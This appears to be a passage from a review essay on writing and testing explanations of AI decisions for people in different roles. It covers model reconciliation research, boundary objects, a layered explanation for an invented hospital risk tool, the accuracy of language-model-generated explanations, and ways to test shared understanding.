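With 16 models, the joint search is about three times as fast as separate searches, but with two models there's no gain. The speedup for 16 models probably overstates the benefit for groups, because two people who disagree about just four conditions produce 16 possible models but hold only two of them. At an average of 59 seconds per model, separate explanations for these two people would take about two minutes, less than half as long as the common one. On these figures, the two approaches would take the same time for around five people.

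The length of an explanation matters more than the time it takes to compute, because a program can run overnight but each person has to read whatever it produces. In *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the first paper on several listeners, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) expected explanations to become much larger as the number of people grows. They suggested that a robot might sometimes prefer an explanation that works for only part of the group.

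The researchers measured explanation length in computer tests, without human participants. They took standard problems about stacking blocks, delivering goods and driving a planetary rover. They simulated a person by deleting five random conditions from each problem, and then made some conditions uncertain. In one block problem, the explanation needed three corrections for the conditions the program was sure of, and six when it also covered the uncertain ones. Across the 30 problems in the 2021 paper, the average rose from 2.0 to 3.7, and only four explanations had no extra corrections.

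These tests simulated uncertainty about a single person, so an extra correction might tell that person nothing new. When people in a real group disagree about a condition, at least one of them is wrong. The correction therefore tells someone something new, although the rest still have to read it.

### Asking first

Asking questions first can shorten an explanation. A conditional explanation is a plan that specifies what to ask and what to correct after each answer. In the rescue setting, the robot might ask the commander whether she knows that a particular path has collapsed. If she does, the robot's plan may already make sense in every mental model she might still have, in which case the robot can stop there.

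The 2021 results cover this method and a faster "anytime" version, which accepts the first explanation it finds and checks its assumptions with the person. The averages below are for the same 30 problems:

| Method | Questions | Corrections | Questions and corrections | Slowest problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1,748 seconds |
| Conditional | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1,783 seconds |
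| Anytime | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 29 seconds |

Asking first removes less than one correction on average and adds more than one question. So it saves effort only if people find it easier to answer a question than to skip a sentence they already know. That could be true in a conversation, but it seems unlikely for a printed page. In a group, asking first may also give people different explanations, which the common explanation was supposed to avoid.

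Sreedharan and colleagues also raise an ethical concern. By asking first, the robot exploits gaps in the person's knowledge to say less, which some might see as lying by omission. They add that people also select which reasons to give, and they leave the question open.

Suppose the hospital patient's score would be above 15 even if the tool had used this morning's blood pressure reading. A program could ask the doctor whether a score above 15 means medication, and stop once the doctor says yes. The recommendation then makes sense to the doctor, who still wrongly believes that the tool used this morning's reading. This does no harm today, but the same belief could lead to the wrong prescription for the next patient. Any explanation that aims only to make one decision acceptable can leave such a belief uncorrected, whether or not it starts with a question. The hospital could prevent this by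 listing corrections that every explanation must include, even when the decision at hand can be explained without them.

### Two facts, then *n*

The same idea works for decisions that aren't plans. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) represents the system's model and the person's model as sets of logical statements. The explanation gives the person enough of the system's statements for the decision to follow logically.

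Here is a small invented case. The hospital's tool advises a new blood pressure reading before anyone decides about tablets. Call this advice *d*. It follows from two facts:

- *a*: the reading on file is two years old
- *b*: if the reading on file is more than a year old, the hospital requires a new one

The doctor knows *b* but not *a*, and the patient knows *a* but not *b*. If *K* is what a person believes, an explanation has to satisfy:

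(*K* ∪ added statements) \ removed statements ⊨ *d*

The symbol ⊨ means that *d* follows logically. The smallest explanation is *a* for the doctor and *b* for the patient. The smallest explanation that works for both is *a* and *b* together, so each person reads one fact they don't need.

If a decision depends on *n* facts and each of *n* roles lacks a different one, each separate explanation contains one fact and the common explanation contains all *n*. Together, the roles then read *n*² facts in the common explanation, of which *n*(*n* − 1) are redundant. With five roles, that is 25 facts read, 20 of them already known. This is the worst case when each role lacks one fact. If all roles lack the same fact, the common explanation is as short as the separate ones and contains nothing redundant.

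More generally, let *Lᵢ* be the set of facts that role *i* lacks. If the decision depends on all of these facts and nobody has to give up a false belief, then:

length of the common explanation = |*L*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Lₙ*|

redundant facts for role *i* = |*L*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Lₙ*| − |*Lᵢ*|

To decide whether to use a common explanation, a team can list what users in each role don't know and compare the lists. It will waste little of readers' time if the lists are nearly the same, but if they hardly overlap, most readers will spend most of their time on things they already know.

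Redundancy has a benefit that the formulas leave out. The doctor and the patient both know *a* and *b* whether they receive separate explanations or a common one, but only the common explanation lets each of them see what the other has read, which makes it easier to discuss.

### When the program doesn't know what people believe

A program can calculate all this only if it has everyone's mental model in writing. This is a demanding requirement, because interviews and card sorts approximate those models at best. Listing some conditions as possible helps only if the person's real belief is among the possibilities.

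One response is to measure an explanation's robustness, which Sreedharan and colleagues define as the total probability of the models in which the explanation succeeds. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, but a hospital with thousands of patients might accept 0.95. It shouldn't calculate robustness by giving each person equal weight regardless of role, though, because failing one auditor among a thousand patients would hardly lower the figure.

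People also hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, weight each of a person's beliefs and look for explanations that make the decision more probable to that person. In one of their examples, accepting the explanation would make the conclusion certain, but the person gives the explanation a probability of less than 10 percent because it conflicts with something they already believe. This probability rises to 50 percent once they drop the conflicting belief. Similarly, a patient who is convinced that a test found damage to his heart may ignore a correct explanation of his score until somebody tells him that there was no such test. The method handles one person at a time and requires that person's weighted beliefs in advance.

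Other researchers try to do without a ready-made model of the person:

- *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) uses people's feedback on a system's actions to learn a stand-in for their mental model.
- In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the system proposes an explanation, the person responds, and they continue until one works. This assumes that both are truthful, understand each other perfectly and describe the task in the same terms.
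- *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) has a large language model predict, from the user's question, where the user's picture differs from the robot's.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) argues that when one worker hands a task to another, the system should establish the current state of the task and record where each piece of information came from. It rejects modelling the recipient because no estimate of what the recipient believes can be verified. This approach is attractive for the hospital because the date of a blood pressure reading is much easier to check than the doctor's beliefs about it. However, such a record can't be adjusted to address a misunderstanding that nobody has thought to look for.

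### Different words and levels of detail

The merging step works only if everyone's model uses the same vocabulary, so someone has to choose common terms first. If the developer's list of conditions contains "most recent systolic value" and the patient's contains "my blood pressure", the program will treat them as two different things. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) devote a chapter of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* to systems whose internal representations have no direct equivalent in human words, and describe how such a system can learn to translate its explanations into an agreed vocabulary.

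A person's mental model can also lack detail without being false. A patient may have no opinion about how the tool fills in missing cholesterol values, because he has never thought about missing values. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, represent a less expert person's model as a simplified version of the system's, with some kinds of fact left out. Their program searches for the smallest amount of detail to put back, even when the person's exact simplification is unknown. They tested it on a range of planning problems and found that it could compute explanations efficiently.

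This approach suits different user roles well in principle, since a developer, a doctor and a patient differ in how detailed their mental models of the tool are as well as in what they get wrong. But it adapts an explanation to one person's level of detail. A conformant explanation for all three would need enough detail for whoever needs the most, and the others might not understand it.

### When the system is wrong

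Model reconciliation treats the system's model as correct and changes only the person's. In the hospital, the latest blood pressure reading in the tool's record is two years old, but the patient knows that a nurse took one this morning. A program that follows the method would try to replace the patient's accurate belief with the outdated record.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the robot and the person should correct each other's models, since neither is likely to start with a complete one. This is harder with several roles, because somebody has to decide whose correction to accept. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a procedure for adjusting estimates of several agents' beliefs until everyone's behaviour makes sense together. The expected result is partial alignment rather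 than full agreement.

### Tests with people, groups and classifiers

Sreedharan and colleagues tested explanations for one person at a time, using maps of a simulated rescue. In the first experiment, 22 people had to explain a route to a teammate with a faulty map. Those who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest set of differences sufficient to explain the route. In another experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's routes were the best available, and most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly.

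The second experiment also exposed a weak assumption in the theory, that people can work out the best plan in their own model as well as a computer can. Around 40 percent of the time, participants didn't ask for an explanation when their own map showed a better route than the robot's. About a third of the time, they asked for one when the robot's route was already the best on their map.

The researchers left conformant explanations out of these experiments, arguing that such explanations have the same properties as ordinary ones and differ only in how the program estimates the person's model. This argument is unconvincing because a conformant explanation can include things the person already knows, which the same researchers warn may annoy people and reduce their trust.

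Most later work has still addressed one person at a time. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) extends model reconciliation to the goals of a system's designer, which may differ from the user's, and evaluates the effect on users' performance, understanding and trust. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses model reconciliation to explain why some problems, such as tasks in an automated warehouse, have no solution.

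Most work on groups concerns teaching or monitoring them. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) looks for examples that teach one task to a class of different learners, and *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) develops ways to teach mixed-ability groups how a robot behaves. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) describes a program that separately estimates each team member's beliefs and the team's shared mental model, so that it could step in when they diverge. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have given a conformant explanation to a real group whose members held different mental models and then measured what each member understood.

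Research on classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories, is even further from computing one explanation for several users. *I-CEE* (2023) selects example images to explain a classifier according to what each user already knows. In its simulations, users predicted the classifier's outputs well after seeing examples chosen for their expertise. An experiment with 100 human participants also found that the method helped people predict the outputs. These results support tailoring explanations to individuals, but they don't test a common explanation. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) discusses model reconciliation as one way to adapt explanations of neural networks to their users, and says that such explanations still need to be tested with real people.

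The hospital's tool has the same difficulty. Its 18 percent comes from a calculation over a whole health record, and no short list of facts implies that number the way *a* and *b* imply a new reading. The method could help explain decisions related to the score, such as why the doctor recommends tablets or why the nurse should measure again, because those follow from rules people can write down.

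## Writing explanations that people in different roles can discuss and pass on

Once a team or a program has chosen the facts and someone has put them into words, other people will retell the explanation as they understood it. In the invented hospital, the developer briefs the doctor, the doctor explains the score to the patient, and the patient tells his wife. An explanation can therefore serve its first reader well and still reach the last person in a very different form.

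### How 18 percent changes on the way

| Conversation (invented) | What the speaker says | What the listener takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to doctor | "Of past patients who scored 18, about 18 percent had a heart attack or stroke within five years." | This patient's risk, as of this morning, is 18 percent. |
| Doctor to patient | "Your risk is 18 percent, which is high." | A test found something wrong with my heart. |
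| Patient to wife | "They found a problem with my heart." | He could have a heart attack any day. |

Everyone here is trying to help, but each person leaves something out. The developer doesn't mention the age of the blood pressure reading. The doctor leaves out the past patients and the five-year period, and adds the word "high", which only means above the hospital's threshold of 15. The patient takes "high" to mean "more likely than not", although about 82 in 100 similar patients had no heart attack or stroke in those five years. By the evening, his account no longer includes the number, and his wife can't work it out from what he tells her.

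### How AI developers explain their work to others

For *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski and colleagues interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM, in ten sessions of 45 minutes to an hour. The interviewees built AI for other teams in the company, then handed it over to them to maintain. In six of the sessions, they went through slides, documents and code they had used to explain their work. The researchers had to leave out one person's material because it was confidential.

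The interviewees described gaps in knowledge, trust and expectations. Most of their clients knew little about machine learning. Clients who were used to fixed rules would point to one piece of data and say that it should always produce a match. When a new version of a model performed no better than the last, the consultant struggled to convince them that nothing was broken.

They used several tactics to close these gaps:

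- They answered questions one at a time, and when the same ones came up again after two or three meetings, collected the answers in a shared document.
- They borrowed the clients' own terms, such as "near match", and showed how the code identified one.
- They picked examples from a problem the clients already cared about.
- They gave each slide a single message, and reused a small table of right and wrong predictions to remind people of earlier discussions.
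- They wrote down what they had learned about the clients' field and asked the clients to correct it.

These tactics took time and didn't always work. The consultant spent two to three days on three slides about precision (the share of a model's positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). The clients then understood both terms better, but still couldn't see what the figures meant for their business.

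Piorkowski and colleagues used shared mental models to interpret their interviews, but they didn't measure anyone's mental model, and they interviewed only the developers' side. They call some tactics best practices because they match what the theory recommends, but they didn't compare projects that used these tactics with projects that didn't. The study is therefore good evidence of what developers do and find difficult, but weak evidence of which tactics work.

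It also describes a "game of telephone", in which experts in the clients' field explain a problem to consultants, who translate it for the data scientists. The researchers hope that better tools will make such go-betweens unnecessary. In *Why Interdisciplinary Teams Fail*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2024) instead see go-betweens as part of the solution. They interviewed six clinical and seven technical experts from two projects on speech and language therapy, and found that people who knew enough about both fields helped by translating between the two groups, for whom even the word "model" can mean different things.

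Both views can be right, because a go-between does harm when the listener has only their retelling but helps when everyone can also see the original. The hospital can't remove the doctor as go-between, since the patient needs the doctor to interpret the score, but it can give the doctor a text for the patient to take home.

### Boundary objects

Yao and colleagues found that discussions also went better when both groups had concrete clinical data in front of them. They call such data a boundary object, something that different groups can use in their own ways but still recognise as the same thing.

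The term comes from Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment shapes the evolution and spread of species. For this he depended on amateur collectors, trappers, farmers, university administrators and a wealthy patron, few of whom cared about his theories. Star and Griesemer distinguish four types of object that let these people work together:

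| Type | Example from the museum | Possible counterpart in the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed collection that people draw on for their own purposes | The stored specimens | The archive of past scores and their explanations |
| Ideal type: a simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The concept of a species | A diagram of how a health record becomes a score |
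| Coincident boundaries: the same outline with different contents | Maps of California, with campsites for collectors and ecological zones for biologists | One patient's score, beside his medical history for the doctor and error rates for the auditor |
| Standardised form: the same fields for everyone to fill in | The form a collector completed for each animal | A blood pressure entry with a value, a date and a name |

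Grinnell also set strict methods. Collectors had to record in a standard notebook where and when they caught each animal, but they didn't need to learn any evolutionary theory. The hospital could treat the nurse's work the same way. A screen that requires a date for every blood pressure reading, and shows that date beside the score, would probably prevent more errors than a lecture on how the tool weighs blood pressure.

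Star and Griesemer write that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation", whereas in research on human teams, shared mental models are supposed to help because people's beliefs are compatible. A common object may be all that the developer and the auditor need, but it isn't enough for the patient. He could cooperate smoothly with the doctor and still decide to take the tablets because he falsely believes a test found damage.

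Flexible meaning is therefore a risk as well as a benefit. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses the term "counterfeit boundary object" for words that seem to pass easily between fields while their meaning changes unnoticed. The paper is about psychological vocabulary in AI governance, but the meaning of "high risk" changes in the same way in the hospital. Star herself later objected, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, that people who used the concept had concentrated on flexible interpretation and neglected how such objects fit into people's work, and how people move back and forth between a loose common version and their own more precise ones. An explanation likewise needs a way to get from the patient's version back to the common one, such as a sheet that he and the doctor can both look at.

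Auditors face this problem with whole systems. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) points out that the same AI system can be something to engineer, to assess under the law and to manage within an organisation. People may treat the same requirement as a specification, an obligation or a benchmark. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) proposes a further artefact for regulatory sandboxes, where technical and regulatory people examine AI systems together. It is meant to help them negotiate what the system and the rules mean before they rely on a common version.

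### Explanations as boundary objects

Ayobi, Stawarz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Explanations as Boundary Objects*, applied the idea to explanations of machine learning. Their project brought AI researchers together with people who have type 1 diabetes to design tools for managing the condition. At one workshop, the AI researchers explained three concepts:

- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, by comparing it to training a dog with cookies
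- anomaly detection, with one graph of blood glucose over time and another that marked four unusual points
- how several programs learn to compete, with a video of animated characters playing hide-and-seek

Afterwards, the first author interviewed people who had taken part. (The paper reports 18 interviews, but the people it lists add up to 14, eight of them with diabetes.)

The dog analogy was the easiest explanation for participants to reuse. One participant, who had only just learned the concept, used it to argue that users should be able to tell a program not to learn a false pattern, which is a sensible design idea. But another couldn't see how anyone would reward an app, and a third pointed out that cookies are no reward for people with diabetes. Participants enjoyed the video but found it hard to connect to their own lives. When they saw the graphs, they wanted to know why the glucose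 readings were unusual, and they didn't necessarily consider a high reading an anomaly if they could explain it themselves.

Ayobi and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to be robust enough to stay correct and flexible enough to fit people's experience. They didn't set out to test whether the explanations worked, and some of the people they interviewed also co-wrote the paper. The idea that explanations should be designed as boundary objects is the researchers' interpretation of what participants said about them.

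*AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026), a workshop paper, criticizes researchers for usually designing explanations for one group at a time, although important decisions pass between people with unequal knowledge and authority. It recommends that the groups develop a vocabulary together, negotiate the explanation over several rounds and keep governing it afterwards. It also proposes ways to measure whether explanations work between groups. The recommendations are plausible, and Piorkowski and colleagues' interviewees did something similar when they borrowed their clients' terms and kept revising their slides. But the paper's argument draws on a single case study of diagnostic communication, which can't show that negotiated explanations lead to better understanding than ones a good writer produces alone.

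### From a list of facts to a text

To follow this advice, a team can start by listing the terms that people in different roles might understand differently, such as "risk", "high", "current" and "accurate", and asking someone in each role to write down what they mean. Where the answers differ, replacing the term is usually better than defining it, because people who retell an explanation will probably leave out the definition. For example, "above 15, the level at which this hospital recommends tablets" is longer than "high" but harder to misunderstand.

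The facts that everyone needs should come next, each written with its conditions in a single sentence that the doctor can read to the patient unchanged. If a condition such as "within five years" is in a separate sentence, someone is likely to leave it out. When people in different roles disagree about a fact, the explanation should include the disagreement. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a design proposal, warns that an explanation shared across an organisation may make coordination easier but suppress disagreement that the public needs to hear about.

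An explanation should state uncertainty beside the fact it affects rather than in a paragraph of warnings at the end. Naming the source of the uncertainty also helps, because each source calls for a different response. No further measurement today will show which 18 of the hundred patients will fall ill, but the nurse can update the old blood pressure reading in a minute. Technical notation rarely helps a mixed audience, and Merry and colleagues call confidence intervals "notoriously unintuitive" for people without training.

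The team then adds the parts for particular roles, each of which should expand on a sentence in the common part and use the same numbers. Finally, someone compares every number, cause and statement about what a person should do across all the parts, because two true statements can still seem to conflict. Suppose the tablets would reduce the number of heart attacks and strokes from 18 to 13 in a hundred people (invented figures). The patient might read that the tablets help 5 people in a hundred, while the doctor reads that they cut the risk by 28 percent, because 5 is 28 percent of 18. A patient who sees both could reasonably wonder how a risk of 18 percent can fall by 28 percent.

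### New Zealand's risk charts

The colour-coded New Zealand risk charts that Merry and colleagues describe already do several of these things. The patient and doctor look at the same square on the chart, so there is no separate version for the patient to misremember or the doctor to paraphrase. The patient can see which facts about him the doctor has used, and can object if one is wrong. The result is a risk band, so neither will mistake it for a precise measurement.

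They can also use the chart to explore "what if?" questions together, for example by comparing the colour of a smoker's square with that of the non-smoker's square beside it. But this comparison shows how people who smoke differ from people who don't, so someone who stops smoking today won't necessarily move to the lower band at once.

A chart like this is possible because the risk model has only a few inputs, so every result fits on the page. The invented tool reads a whole health record, which has too many combinations to print a square for each. A square also wouldn't show that a blood pressure reading is two years old. The hospital could still give doctor and patient one page to look at together, which is the chart's main advantage, but it would have to write the limits in words.

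### A layered explanation for the hospital tool

Here is what the page might look like for the man of 58. Everything in it is invented.

> *For everyone involved.* The tool compared this patient's record with the records of past patients. Of 100 past patients with similar records, about 18 had a heart attack or stroke within five years and about 82 did not. The tool cannot predict which group this patient will be in, and it did not examine his heart. It used his latest blood pressure on file, which is two years old, so a new reading may change the score. The doctor recommends treatment and the patient decides.
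>
> *For the nurse and the doctor.* A new reading can affect the score only after the nurse enters it and someone runs the tool again. It would help to do this before discussing tablets, because the score of 18 is close to 15, the level at which this hospital recommends them.
>
> *For the doctor and the patient.* If 100 people with this score took the tablets for five years, about 13 would have a heart attack or stroke, instead of about 18. Age raised this score the most, followed by blood pressure.
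>
> *For the patient.* You can't change your age, but you can lower your blood pressure. You can ask the doctor whether your new reading is in the record, and you can ask for another doctor to review the recommendation.
>
> *For the auditor.* The attached table gives error rates by age group. The company has not tested whether a score of 18 corresponds to the same risk for women as for men in this version of the tool.
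>
> *For the developer.* If a record contains no cholesterol value, the tool uses the average for the patient's age. Doctors can send questions about missing values to the support address.

The part for the doctor and the patient gives them the same ranking of factors, and the common part contradicts the patient's belief about a test.

Some sentences will have to move to a different part of the page for other patients. The lack of a test on women matters little to this man, so it can stay in the auditor's part. For a woman, it would limit how far her score could be relied on, so it would belong in the common part. The page also needs a date and the tool's version number, because every figure on it may be out of date as soon as the nurse enters the new reading.

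### Using an explanation in the consultation

Clinicians seem to want explanations they can use in conversation. In *It's Not Just for Trust*, Morrison, Li and colleagues (2026) developed explanations for an AI decision-support system over several rounds with clinical stakeholders, then used a detailed prototype to find out how else people might use them. They found four uses: exploring treatment options together, reflecting on treatment plans, communicating with other stakeholders and teaching people about health. All four can involve a second person, so designing only for the clinician at the screen would miss much of the explanations' purpose. The findings concern how clinical stakeholders would use explanations, and don't show that patients understood them.

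Before a patient agrees to a treatment, the doctor must explain what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. In the position paper *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) draw lessons for AI from the history of informed consent. They argue that explaining an AI system, and disclosing that one is in use, recognises people's dignity. An explanation can be targeted instead of complete, and both formal rules and professional norms can enforce it. The standard for a good explanation will change with technology and social expectations, which supports the workshop paper's call for continuing governance.

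A signature on a consent form shows that a patient received the information but does not show that he understood it, and the same would be true if a hospital ticked a box for "AI explanation given". The hospital would learn more if the doctor asked the patient to say in his own words what the 18 means. If he mentions damage to his heart, the doctor can go back to the common part while they are both looking at it.

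### Rewording by language models

Most hospitals would not have time to write six parts by hand for every patient, so a language model is an obvious way to produce them. People seem to like the results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and images that explained AI predictions, with and without a generated text. They had told the language model to write for non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers at once, so each text was a common explanation. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

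Truss and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood, but didn't test their actual understanding or compare roles. They also instructed the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so some of the extra trust may have come from good news about the AI rather than from a clearer explanation.

Whether the texts are true is a separate matter. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, schooling and law school admission to the people affected. The models received feature-attribution scores from SHAP, and the researchers then checked the texts against those scores:

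| Language model | Values stated correctly | Direction of influence correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most errors of direction were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. The text presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision, because that sounded more sensible. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini's text presented it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so the text got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of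 men. A hospital can expect similar errors wherever its tool departs from common medical beliefs, and a doctor may not notice them because they sound right.

Writing several versions creates more chances for error. If each of three role-specific texts covered three factors and errors were independent, at least one factor's direction would be wrong in about 12 percent of cases with the most accurate model in the table, and in about 40 percent with the next best. Errors probably aren't independent, because the same value tends to trigger the same mistake. All three versions may therefore contain the same mistake, so someone has to check them against the original scores as well as against each other.

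Smaller studies point to the same need for checking, though they use different measures:

- In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a language model explained predictions about intensive-care patients on its own. Its explanations fitted the predicted level of risk in 93 percent of 14 cases, but in half of them it named none of the main factors behind the prediction.
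- In *CHiRPE* (2026), which concerns a tool for predicting psychosis, 6.76 percent of the statements in summaries by a small language model contradicted their source.
- In *NEURON* (2026), generated clinical texts covered about 94 percent of what drove the predictions, and named nearly the same factors each time the researchers repeated the process.

One remedy is to have a second program check the text. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) compares each factor's rank, direction and value with the original scores and sends corrections to the program that wrote the text.

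In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) extend this to several roles. Their system stores the facts about a prediction of diabetes or stroke on a fixed card. For each of three audiences (clinicians, patients and data scientists), one language model plans the explanation, another writes it and a third reviews it against the card, with up to two rounds of revision. In one explanation written for a patient, the reviewing model found that high blood pressure and gender were listed as reasons for a prediction of stroke, when both had made that prediction less likely.

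Of the three versions, the patient's left out the raw values and was the easiest to read, but it still scored at grade 12, about the final year of American high school. Other language models consistently matched each version to its audience, and ranked this system's texts for clinicians and patients above those of simpler systems. For data scientists, a single prompt that named the audience did better. The human test was small, with five people in each group, and each group rated only the texts written for it.

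Musicco and colleagues' reviewer compares each version with the card, not with the other versions. This catches false statements, but two versions can both match the card and still emphasise different factors. A team could find these differences by also listing the factors, directions and numbers in each version and comparing the lists. A language model can do most of the listing. The model Van den Bulck and colleagues used to extract such details made no mistakes in 94 of the 100 texts they checked by hand, so a person would still need to check a sample.

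The safest way to use a language model in the hospital would be to have it reword only the parts written for particular roles. People would write and approve the shared sentences once, and software would fill in the patient's figures. The doctor and the patient could then point to the same sentence, and the patient's wife could read it that evening.

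## Testing whether an explanation works for every role

The hospital's layered page is accurate and its parts agree with each other, but that doesn't show that it works. The patient might give up after two sentences, or everyone might understand it and still decide exactly as they would have without it. A test therefore needs three levels:

| Level | Task | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each role understands | People answer questions about new cases alone | Correct answers, reported for each role |
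| The roles understand compatibly | People in every role answer the same questions alone | Questions that all roles get right, and questions on which they agree but are wrong |
| They decide better together | People in different roles settle a case jointly | Good decisions, compared with groups that had no explanation |

### Whether each role understands

The quickest test is to ask people whether they understand. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists several studies that did this by having people rate statements such as "The barplot with feature contribution is easy to interpret". It also lists a study that tested understanding by asking people to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis. Ratings measure only whether people feel they understand, so a team should collect both measures and never combine them into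 one score.

Users' feeling that they understand a system can support a theory without showing that they learned anything. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about AI systems they had chosen themselves. Those who found their system well explained also tended to say that they understood it. Users also estimated their own "trust calibration", the fit between their trust and the system's real performance. Rehman acknowledges that users may overestimate their understanding.

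For tested understanding, Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, used three types of task that would suit the hospital:

- Predict an output: what score band will the tool give this new record?
- Change an output: which change to the record would bring the score below 15?
- Find an error: could the tool really have produced this score from this record?

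In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend analysing each question separately because questions differ in difficulty. Like Hoffman and colleagues, they also suggest asking people how confident they are. A patient who is sure that the tool examined his heart needs more help than one who says he doesn't know.

Some questions should be the same for every role, such as how old a blood pressure reading can be. Others should cover work specific to one role. According to Stumpf and colleagues, an auditor's understanding matters, but how much the auditor relies on the tool doesn't, because an auditor's job is to check it.

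### Whether the roles understand compatibly

Suppose the hospital tests two explanations on doctors, nurses and patients (all numbers invented):

| | Doctors | Nurses | Patients | Average | All three right, at least | All three right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 90% | 85% | 35% | 70% | 10% | 35% |
| Explanation B | 72% | 70% | 68% | 70% | 10% | 68% |

If each question has three possible answers, 35 percent is barely better than guessing, so patients have learned almost nothing from explanation A, even though the explanations look equally good on average. The patients' low score also limits how much correct understanding the three roles can share, since they can't all be right more often than the patients are.

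Separate scores for each role still don't show whether people understand the same things. If a doctor and a patient are each right on 70 of 100 questions, each is wrong on 30. When their mistakes never fall on the same question, 60 questions have one wrong answer and both people are right on only 40. When their mistakes always coincide, both are right on 70. For yes-or-no questions, the possibilities look like this:

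| Where the mistakes fall | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on different questions | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Independently of each other | 49 | 42 | 9 | 58 |
| Always on the same questions | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

It isn't obvious which row is best. The pair in the bottom row agree about everything, so neither can correct the other on the 30 questions they both get wrong. In the top row, at least one of them always knows the right answer, so the two could in principle get everything right by talking, if they can tell which of them to believe. If they never talk, they will act on different beliefs most of the time. A team should therefore report all of these numbers, along with the overlap and accuracy measures it used before writing the explanation.

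Experts can't replace this test with their own judgement of how clear an explanation is. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose grading interpretation methods on five tiers, including whether the results mean the same thing to all stakeholders. They warn that "bias" can mean a systematic error to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator. But they assign the grades themselves, and they rate one method "robust" on this tier partly because its findings have an unambiguous meaning "across biologists", who are a single profession.

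### Whether they decide better together

At the third level, a doctor, a nurse and a patient discuss a record and choose between starting tablets, waiting and taking a new reading. Many treatment decisions depend on what the patient values, and an outsider cannot mark those right or wrong, so the test should use cases where the facts determine the next step. For the man of 58, that step is to take a new blood pressure reading.

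Everyone should record a private choice before and after the discussion. If the three together do no better than their best member did alone, the discussion has added nothing. The test must include cases that the tool gets wrong, because otherwise a group that follows it blindly will get every case right.

### Alignment, translation and contestability

*AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* proposes metrics for communication between roles, including interpretive alignment, translational load and contestability. The hospital could develop a way to measure each one.

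Interpretive alignment would measure how often people in different roles draw compatible conclusions from an explanation. Each person writes down what the 18 means and what should happen next. Two raters who don't know the writers' roles then judge whether the two answers in each pair could both be true and lead to the same action. The team should report the share of compatible pairs and, separately, how many of those pairs are also correct.

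Translational load would be the work someone in one role does to pass an explanation on to someone in another. To measure it, a researcher would have a doctor read the explanation and then explain it to a patient who hasn't seen it. The researcher would record the time taken, the patient's follow-up questions and how many facts reach the patient along with the conditions attached to them. Time alone would be misleading, because a doctor who only says "your risk is high" would finish in seconds but leave out most of the explanation.

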